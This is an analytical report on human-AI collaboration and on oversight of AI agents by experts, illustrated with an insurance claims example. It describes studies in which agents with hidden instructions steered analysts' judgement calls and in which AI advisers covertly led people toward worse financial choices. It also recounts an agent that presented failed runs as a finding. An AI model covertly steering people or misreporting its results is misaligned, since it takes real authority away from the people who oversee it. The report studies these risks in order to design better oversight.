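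The 2024 meta-analysis reached the same overall result from almost entirely different studies. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cautions that most of these experiments predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The 2026 analysis largely answers that objection, since it excluded simple classifiers and still found that pairs did worse than the better of the two alone.

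The most useful result from 2024 concerns who was stronger to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, adding the AI produced a pair better than either, by *g* = 0.46. Where the AI alone beat people, the pair fell short of the AI by *g* = 0.54. One experiment within the collection shows both outcomes with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
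|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds gained nine points from working with an AI that was worse at the task than they were. On hotel reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance, the AI helped them a great deal, but they would have done better still by copying its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They present this as a hypothesis, which seems right because none of these figures measures that ability directly.

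Task type mattered too. In the 2024 data, pairs showed a loss on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and a gain on creation tasks such as writing (*g* = 0.19, though this could be chance). In the 2026 data, the AI was well ahead of people on decision tasks but closer to them on creation tasks. This may explain part of the 2024 difference, since a pair has more to lose when its AI is far ahead. An insurer's yes-or-no questions about fraud and cover are decision tasks, while a letter explaining a settlement is closer to a creation task.

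The 2026 analysis also found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts beforehand, too few to support a conclusion. The newer result is more encouraging but still exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

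The effect of explanations is harder to interpret. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 results, but in the 2026 results people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answer. Explanations may help experts judge the AI's advice, but the same gain would appear if they simply persuaded people to accept more of it.

### Settling disagreements

Return to the adjuster who is right 80% of the time about inflated stock figures and the agent that is right 90% of the time. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a case that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. Then:

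- both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases;
- only the agent is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%;
- only the adjuster is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%;
- both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the adjuster and the agent disagree in 18% + 8% = 26% of cases. Assume also that the adjuster leaves an answer alone when the two agree. Everything the pair gains or loses then depends on *q*, the share of disagreements that the adjuster settles correctly:

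accuracy of the pair = 72% + 26% × *q*.

The adjuster must settle more than 18/26 (about 69%) of disagreements correctly to beat the agent's 90%, and more than 8/26 (about 31%) to beat the adjuster's own 80%.

| How the adjuster settles disagreements | Share settled correctly | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 31% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 85% |
| Follows the agent in a random 70% | 58% | 87% |
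| Always follows the agent | 69% | 90% |
| Picks the right answer three times in four | 75% | 91.5% |
| Always picks the right answer | 100% | 98% |

An adjuster who settles every disagreement with the agent by tossing a coin still shows five points of augmentation. Augmentation is therefore weak evidence that a person contributes anything, because people working with a stronger AI get it by deferring some of the time, whether or not they defer in the right cases. Following the agent in a random 70% of disagreements, instead of tossing a coin, adds another two points without any improvement in the adjuster's judgement. An explanation that made the agent more persuasive could have the same effect.

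The hotel reviews fit the same pattern. If the errors there were independent, people and AI disagreed on about 48% of reviews, and people had to settle about 69% of those correctly to match the AI. Their actual score of 69% implies that they managed about 60%. That is better than chance and not good enough. (This is a rough calculation, since the experiment may not satisfy either assumption.)

In an individual case, overriding the agent helps only if the adjuster is more likely than the agent to be right. Across all their disagreements, the adjuster is right only 31% of the time, so feeling fairly sure is a poor reason to override. Knowing a fact that the agent never had is a much better reason. For example, the adjuster might have walked through the warehouse and seen from the dust that half the racking had been empty for years, which purchase records don't show.

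Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because an adjuster and an agent who read the same file will often fall for the same forged invoice. Suppose they are wrong together in 6% of cases instead of 2%, with their individual accuracy unchanged. They now disagree in only 18% of cases, the adjuster must settle 78% of those correctly to beat the agent, and even a perfect adjuster reaches only 94%. If the adjuster is wrong whenever the agent is, review cannot improve on the agent. A better agent is also harder to beat. With independent errors and an agent that is right 95% of the time, the adjuster must settle 83% of disagreements correctly.

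The arithmetic gives every error the same weight, but an insurer would not. Accusing an honest trader of fraud and overpaying a dishonest one have different costs, so an expert working with AI could be less accurate overall and still avoid the more expensive mistakes.

### Second opinions and sorting in medicine

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested the second-opinion design in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Professional radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated its agreement as independent evidence even though it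 had drawn on the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, the best system would usually send a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

That experiment is now old, and its AI only made predictions from images. A later randomised trial with a language model had a similar outcome. According to Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it gained almost none of the available benefit. Sánchez found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and this one used written case descriptions rather than patients, so the gap may be a different size in a clinic.

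The Swedish MASAI trial used AI differently, mainly to choose which breast scans a second radiologist should read. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in the trial's AI group, software first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and only those scoring 10, roughly a tenth of the total, went to two. The radiologists also saw the score. For scans scoring 8 or more, they read the image first without help and then again with the software's marks on suspicious areas.

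Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the work involved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years.

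| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, without raising more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI procedure was not more than 20% worse, and it did. The additional detections may not all have helped the women. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, judging by the rates. Some of the rest would presumably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes,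 the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The MASAI trial showed that the screening service improved when it added AI, which is augmentation. It had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether experts and AI do better together than either alone. It also can't separate the benefit of the sorting from that of the marks, because the AI group had both. The ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closer to testing synergy. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. These figures suggest that the radiologist added something to the AI, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the figures leave out false alarms. More evidence will come from a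 trial that England launched in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

An insurer could apply the second-opinion design by having an agent show an adjuster its verdict on every claim. It could apply the MASAI design by having the agent score every claim for the risk of a wrong payment, then assigning one adjuster to most claims and two to the riskiest. With the MASAI design, the firm can benefit without adjusters having to work out how far to trust the agent on each claim. But the design depends heavily on the scores, because a claim wrongly rated as safe gets less attention than before, although one adjuster still reviews it. An insurer that lets the agent pay low-risk claims without an adjuster goes further than the MASAI trial did.

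### How good agents now are at expert work

Which of these results applies to a firm depends on whether its experts are still better than the agent, and that changes quickly. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards that Epoch expects of its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

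Some of the failures would be hard for a hurried reviewer to notice. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work involving judgement. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The group has partly automated that step.

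A repeat in November with newer models had the same overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including those two, met the employee standard.

Epoch compared the models with the standard it sets for its staff, not with scores its staff achieved, and employees presumably fall short of that standard now and then. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people more directly in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that bar on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.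 A firm that still divided work between people and agents based on the 2025 figure would be well out of date, although the best agent still falls short of the professional on most projects.

Neither test covers insurance claims, but both suggest that whether the person or the AI is better varies by task within one job. On the warehouse claim, the agent is probably better at matching 600 purchase invoices to a stock list, and the adjuster is probably better at deciding what the inspector's remark about the pallets means for the claim. If so, the 2024 results would be a reason to let the adjuster use the agent's advice on the pallets, and a reason not to have the adjuster second-guess the matching without new information. An insurer can use closed files to test which of them matches invoices better, but it would struggle to test which of them interprets the pallet remark better.

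### What expertise adds when directing an agent

In most of the experiments described so far, the expert came in at the end and chose whether to accept an answer. An expert can also contribute at the start by telling the agent what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

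A model read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catching the month-end case it gets wrong. The analysis compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, by users with similar occupations. Sessions with novices reached a verified success, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. The difference was proportionally larger when something went wrong, with 4% of novices' troubled sessions ending in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'.

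Experts also delegated more. Each of their instructions set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. People in software jobs had verified success in 30% of sessions, only slightly more than the 26% for everyone else. Knowing the subject helped more, and most of that benefit came from a working knowledge, since experts did only modestly better than intermediate users.

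These figures are weaker evidence than a trial would provide. Anthropic sells the product, and it used its own model to rate both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who writes precise instructions and says clearly when the job is done could score higher on both without getting better software. The data also cover only sessions directed by a person, so they show that knowledgeable users do better than ignorant ones, but not how the agent would have done alone.

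Still, they suggest that the adjuster could also spend time informing the agent early, which the disagreement arithmetic leaves out. If the adjuster tells the agent on Monday that the policy has a precautions condition, that the inspector's report bears on it, and that the racking was half empty, the agent can use those facts in every later step. An adjuster who sees only the finished recommendation on Thursday has to notice that those points are missing and then decide whether they are enough to overturn it.

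## Whether the expert who signs off is really deciding

An adjuster who briefs the agent on Monday helps to shape the claim. One who first sees it on Thursday, as a finished recommendation, mostly chooses whether to object. Insurers that treat the Thursday signature as proof that a person is in charge rely on a short argument:

1. An expert approves the result.
2. Whoever approves a result controls it.
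3. So the expert's judgement governs the result.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about experts who hand work to an agent, which is that the agent does the calculations and offers advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. A log can prove that the expert approved the work, but saying that the expert "controls" it can mean two different things.

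### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows most about the options.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out what the available projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows the projects picks the best one. A boss who doesn't know them, but does know that some would be disastrous, does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to pick blindly. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability

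(1 − *E*) × *e*,

although the boss keeps the right to decide throughout.

The model also shows why a sensible boss might stop looking. Let *B* be what the best project is worth to the boss, and let *α* be the chance that the subordinate's favourite is just as good for the boss (otherwise it is worth nothing). Looking yields *B*, and not looking yields *α* × *e* × *B* on average, so the gain from looking is

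(1 − *αe*) × *B*.

Suppose a claims agent always reaches a recommendation, so that *e* is 1. If an adjuster would have agreed with 80% of the recommendations, reading the file is worth 20% of *B*. At 98% agreement it is worth 2%, though the file still takes half an hour to read. The adjuster may well read less as the agent improves, without being lazy or biased, and the agent gains real authority even though no one's job description changes. Aghion and Tirole note that overload and urgent decisions have a similar effect.

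Their subordinates are people with interests of their own. The point holds even if an AI agent has no interests, as long as it favours one of two defensible answers and the adjuster hasn't looked into the other.

The adjuster finds nothing wrong with the draft letter that offers the wholesaler £390,000 and doesn't mention the pallets, and signs it. If the same adjuster would also have signed a letter that cut the payment because the pallets stood too close to the charger, then the draft determined the result that the adjuster authorised. An insurer can't run one claim twice to find out, but a researcher can give many experts the same task, with agents that favour opposite answers, and compare what the experts decide.

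### A trial with a coin flip

In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported a randomised trial in which fifty practitioners of causal inference (working out from data whether one thing caused another) did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysis concerned a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service, which about 40% had signed up for. The board was deciding whether to expand the service or stop it. It would expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity. The most detailed press account of the set-up is 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), which is sensational but gives many figures.

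Each analyst had to make four judgement calls to reach an answer, each with two options. A separate coin flip for each analyst and each call decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option and make the best honest case for it, without lying or falsifying data. It could change its mind if the evidence clearly favoured the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

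| Choice | Options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how they changed after enrolment, or by their levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

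Across the four choices, analysts went with the agent 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have matched the coin about half the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues also found that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. This is consistent with the 86% figure. If the agent settled 72% of the choices and had no effect on the other 28%, analysts would also match the coin by chance in half of that 28%, which adds 14% and brings the total to 86%.

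Even analysts with their own view often deferred to the agent. 新智元 reports that in 38 cases, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent responded. When the agent disagreed, 60% switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes on the background material and wrote a detailed plan before asking the agent to build the model. The agent argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

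The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. An agent that favoured expanding the service raised the share of analysts who recommended it by 17 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.069). The agent could still steer the recommendation without arguing for it, because each earlier choice could move the estimate by several points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

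An insurer could easily reproduce this pattern. It might have an adjuster decide the final settlement but let the agent choose which earlier years to compare the wholesaler's sales with, whether to count a seasonal contract as lost, and when the business should have been able to reopen. Each choice might move the £130,000 claim for lost income by £20,000, but the adjuster would see only the total.

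### What the analysts said afterwards

When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although most remembered accurately what they had chosen. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once, averaging 71 and 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, according to 新智元.

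The analysts who didn't mention the agent were not necessarily deceiving themselves. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and an argument can be good even if a machine supplied it. An adjuster who writes "the inspector found no breach of the charger's manual" has no duty to add who noticed. The trial also doesn't distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who went along without being persuaded. Either way, a written justification is poor evidence of who decided, because an analyst whose coin had landed the other way would probably have justified the opposite choice just as fluently.

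This also limits what a second reviewer can do. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, points out that a review that looks only for errors won't find this kind of influence, because there is nothing wrong with the decision. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, is similarly concerned that an analysis with correct code and calculations can still rest on choices its author barely considered.

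### How far to trust the trial

Herdagdelen and colleagues deliberately amplified the agent's preferences by instructing it to argue for one side, so 86% probably overestimates everyday deference to an ordinary agent. But ordinary agents also have preferences. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran an agent without the hidden instructions, it made the same five choices (the four above and the recommendation) in 91% of runs. An uninstructed agent may argue less firmly, and the trial did not test how many analysts would then follow it.

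The trial also used a single task of about an hour, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. An adjuster who has handled warehouse fires for twenty years might be better at resisting the AI's influence. However, IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the effect, though with only 50 people the trial could have missed a modest difference.

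The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, which gives less protection against researchers seeing the data and then choosing the analysis with the most striking result. This hardly threatens the main finding, an effect of 72 points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), because no plausible choice of method would produce an effect that large if there were none. The late registration matters more for the borderline result on the final recommendation.

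An insurer considering taking the agent away can compare the analysts who used it with the eleven in the same study who chose to work without it. According to 新智元, six of the eleven made serious errors of method or coding that invalidated their estimates, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The eleven also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap in errors. But the analysts were not randomly assigned, and people who turn down a coding agent may differ in skill, habits or effort from people who accept one, so the comparison is only suggestive.

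The two results are compatible, because an agent can prevent many mistakes and also decide questions that have no wrong answer. A firm that measures only errors will see that the agent reduces mistakes, but not that it has taken over some of the expert's decisions.

### Why reviewers go along

Psychologists and engineers have studied passive reviewers for decades, and they distinguish several causes that need different remedies.

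Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own evidence should lead them to reject it. An adjuster who remembers half-empty racking but accepts the agent's £90,000 for stock because the invoices add up shows this bias. Strictly speaking, the trial did not measure it, because neither option in each choice was wrong. Herdagdelen and colleagues likewise note that most research on overreliance assumes a correct answer against which to judge the person.

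Anchoring explains the trial better. People tend to stay close to the first figure or proposal they hear, even when they adjust it. According to Cornelißen, the AI agent had stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of the choices, and many analysts probably had no view yet. Experience may offer little protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, whereas the estate agents largely denied it.

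Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving an agent's prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This has nothing to do with persuasion. Suppose an adjuster is asked to approve 60 payments a day and one in a hundred is wrong. In a five-day week, three of the 300 payments should be refused, and reading the other 297 carefully would not change the decision. More approval gates would make the fatigue worse unless the firm also gave the adjuster more time.

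Loss of skill happens over years. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do, the less its operator practises and the less they know about the current situation when the system fails. The operator then has to take over the cases that the machine could not handle. A claims adjuster who has not valued a burned warehouse in three years would have to judge whether the agent has valued this one properly.

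The evidence that AI agents erode experts' skills is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues bring together studies of reduced vigilance, weaker critical thinking and overreliance, but theirs is a position paper and its sources cover many kinds of technology. Dobler (2026), in *Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?*, reports an Anthropic study in which developers with AI help understood their code 17% less well. That finding concerns what people take in while they work, not whether they lose skills they already have. It is still relevant to new adjusters, who may never acquire the knowledge that reviewing requires. Mitchell and colleagues also raise this danger, and it may be more serious for an insurer than skill loss, because today's experienced reviewers learned the job before agents could do it.

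### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers have more practice at supervising agents than any other profession. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, of whom 13 had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents daily. They found four kinds of oversight:

- **Control beforehand:** the developer configures the agent's limits before giving it any task.
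- **Co-planning:** the developer and the agent work out the approach together.
- **Monitoring:** the developer watches the agent work and steps in when necessary.
- **Review afterwards:** the developer checks the finished code.

Half of the expert's deciding happens before the agent has produced anything to approve. A developer who sets limits and helps to write the plan has real authority over much of the result, perhaps more than a colleague who reads every line at the end. The argument from approval leaves out this earlier work because it assumes that all the control lies in the final sign-off.

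The reviews were less thorough. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues, citing the same research, add that developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. Both shortcuts are reasonable most of the time, but a test checks only what its author thought to test, and an agent can depart from its plan, as the claims agent did when it counted a delivery twice. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers settle for oversight that is "efficient, not perfect".

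Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all of them used agents regularly, so the interviews cannot show how common each habit is. The researchers expect people who understand agents less well to struggle more. An adjuster has another disadvantage, because no test suite can check whether a small wholesaler took reasonable precautions.

### Expertise, independence and effective authority

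In a November 2026 essay, the management scholar Nicolai Foss named three conditions for real oversight: expertise, independence and effective authority. They are a useful checklist for the adjuster, who can meet any two and still not be making the decision.

Expertise is the easiest condition for firms to document, but it protects against some failures better than others. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) observed 20 professionals using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company sets for job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, which meant they finished less. In the coin-flip trial, expertise made no reliable difference. Both studies are small, but a plausible reason for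 the different results is that an expert can find errors in an invalid solution but not in a defensible choice. When the agent's choices are defensible, an expert who looks hard for errors can still follow its preference every time.

To judge independently, an adjuster needs at least some basis for a view other than what the agent supplied. An adjuster who reads only the agent's summary has none, however skilled. Visiting the warehouse or reading the inspector's report before the agent's draft provides one. A second reviewer who uses the same model adds less independence than it seems. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned that teams relying on one model with the same default preferences could produce a false consensus. For example, ten adjusters might agree about the pallets because ten copies of the agent gave them the same argument.

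An expert who is formally allowed to refuse may still lack effective authority. The research institute Data & Society (2026) advises firms to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. An adjuster with twenty seconds per claim lacks the time, and one whose manager requires a written explanation for every refusal but not for approvals has a reason to approve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, which is a better test than a job title.

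People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests that records of overrides can show whether anybody uses the authority to overrule the agent. But a lack of overrides is hard to interpret. If an adjuster has refused none of 15,000 payments in a year, the agent may be excellent or the adjuster may have stopped checking. Approval records are even less informative. As behavioralengineer observes in *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a three-second approval looks like any other on a compliance dashboard.

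Regulators have begun to accept that having a human in the process is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that this alone is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the arrangement is badly set up or the person has no control over the system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) is harsher about the EU's AI Act, objecting that it offers neither evidence nor clearly defined requirements to support its claim that oversight works.

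### Remedies for passive approval

An obvious way to limit anchoring is to record the expert's view before the agent gives its own. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which the agent asks for the user's view first, but their data support it only moderately. In the 38 cases where analysts had already stated a preference, the agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all choices. These cases were not a random sample, and analysts who state a view first may simply hold firmer ones. Stating a view first therefore seems to weaken the agent's influence without removing it.

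The record also shows when adjusters change their decisions. If an adjuster writes "probable breach of the precautions condition, reduce" on Monday, before opening the draft, and approves full payment on Thursday, the insurer can ask what changed. If the agent had found the charger's manual, which permits pallets at one metre, the adjuster learned something relevant. If the agent's draft was persuasive but added no new facts, a colleague should look at the claim. Across a few hundred claims, the insurer could also compare how often adjusters switched with how often they had a new fact to justify it. Adjusters have to write the note before they open the draft, and it has to be short, or they will start writing it afterwards.

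A firm can also have the agent argue both sides. Cornelißen reports that the agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and that in 39% of the choices the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts therefore often never saw the opposing case, and supplying it would probably help. Herdagdelen and colleagues recommend that agents give the strongest argument for each option, but they did not test this. Because the same agent would write both arguments, it could make one weaker without anyone intending it. An insurer could reduce this risk by varying which side comes first and withholding the agent's recommendation until the adjuster has chosen.

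Either of these works only if somebody notices that there is a choice. Turner suggests standing instructions that make the agent list its analytical choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. In the warehouse claim, the list would include "treated the precautions condition as met", and the adjuster would have to see it before signing.

Friction means deliberately making approval slower or harder at chosen points. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because careful reasoning takes effort, and people do not easily switch to it in the middle of routine work. Iqbal's study is consistent with this, since the experts who slowed down did sounder work, though less of it. But those experts chose to slow down. A compulsory pause might make an adjuster equally careful, or the adjuster might just wait thirty seconds and click. Every extra prompt also adds to approval fatigue,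 leaving less attention for the important ones. It makes more sense to let the agent request documents without approval, and to require the adjuster to type a reason when approving the agent's decision that the policy covers the loss.

Explanations have the most mixed record. Dhanorkar and colleagues' survey of earlier research includes evidence that people decide better when a system explains what would have changed its answer, and that they over-rely on it less when it expresses uncertainty in words. It also includes evidence that users misread explanations, and that explanations can mislead them and worsen automation bias. In the coin-flip trial, the agent explained its preferences, and most analysts then used those explanations as their own. An adjuster may similarly paste the agent's explanation into the file instead of using it to check the agent. Explanations are safer when they point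 to something the adjuster can verify, such as the two invoices with the same number, than when they argue for a conclusion.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping up their professional skills. Rotation should help with fatigue, because a reviewer who visits a site after two hours of approvals has less time to lose concentration. It does not address anchoring, because a well-rested adjuster still reads the same one-sided draft. Moving between approval queues does not maintain an adjuster's skills either, but working one claim in ten from the original documents, without the agent, does. It also shows the insurer what its adjusters would decide on their own.

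No one has yet tested any of these remedies in a trial like the one that exposed the problem. An insurer could do so cheaply by randomly assigning claims to either the current procedure or one in which adjusters record their own view before seeing the agent's, then comparing how often adjusters disagree with the agent and why.

### When the agent is better

One could argue that this deference is sensible. If the agent is usually right, an adjuster who follows it gets better results than one who thinks independently. The experiments in the previous section support this for questions with a correct answer, where people on average made a stronger AI's results worse. On causal-inference tasks like the one in the trial, agents and human economists reached similar median estimates, though the humans produced more extreme estimates, according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A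 Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). AI reviewers also ranked the agents' work above the humans', although a ranking by AI is weak evidence that it was better.

For the matching of 600 invoices, the reply seems right. But it defends the agent and gives up the argument from approval. If the adjuster should follow the agent whatever it finds, the adjuster's judgement doesn't govern the result, and the insurer is paying for a signature. It would do better to let the agent do the matching and spend the adjuster's time elsewhere. (Whether the signature still has a use in deciding who answers for the claim is a separate matter.)

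People also seem to defer to bad advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence.

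Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a similar finding by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, from an experiment on everyday financial and emotional decisions. The researchers gave some of the AI advisers a hidden aim of steering people towards worse options. People with those advisers had roughly five to eight times the odds of preferring a worse option, and at least three-quarters of those who were misled called the adviser helpful. Neither experiment used professionals working in their own field, and an adjuster would presumably spot a worthless fund. But both show that people's willingness to follow an AI isn't evidence that it deserves to be followed. To defer for good reasons, an adjuster needs outside evidence of the agent's accuracy on that kind of step, because good and bad advice feel much the same to the person receiving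 them.

The reply fails for judgement calls, because "better" has no agreed meaning in them. For instance, whether to pay for the stock at once or investigate for three weeks depends on how much harm the insurer thinks a delay does. Suppose the insurer receives 500 such claims a year, each with a 20% chance of a £40,000 overpayment, and its adjusters follow whichever course the agent favours. If the agent favours investigating, about 400 honest traders wait three weeks for their money. If it favours paying, the insurer overpays about 100 dishonest traders by a total of £4 million. Either policy could be reasonable, but nobody at the insurer has chosen it, even though the file for each claim contains an adjuster's signature and a well-argued reason.

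## Who answers for a decision an agent helped to make

Suppose instead that the claims agent treats the pallets as a breach of the precautions condition and drafts a refusal of the whole claim, and the adjuster signs it after a quick look. The charger's manual permits pallets at one metre, but neither the agent nor the adjuster has opened it. The wholesaler, with no warehouse and no money, closes four months later. Its owner asks who is responsible, which could mean at least four things.

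### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated several senses of "responsibility" in 1968, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, revised his list for AI. For a firm that uses agents, the following division is the most useful:

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | In the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Having helped to bring the outcome about | The agent, the adjuster, and the manager who set the agent up |
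| Blame | Having done wrong without a justification or excuse | Anyone who should have checked the manual and could have |
| Accountability | Having to explain the decision, correct it and bear its consequences | The insurer, and whomever it has put in charge of such claims |
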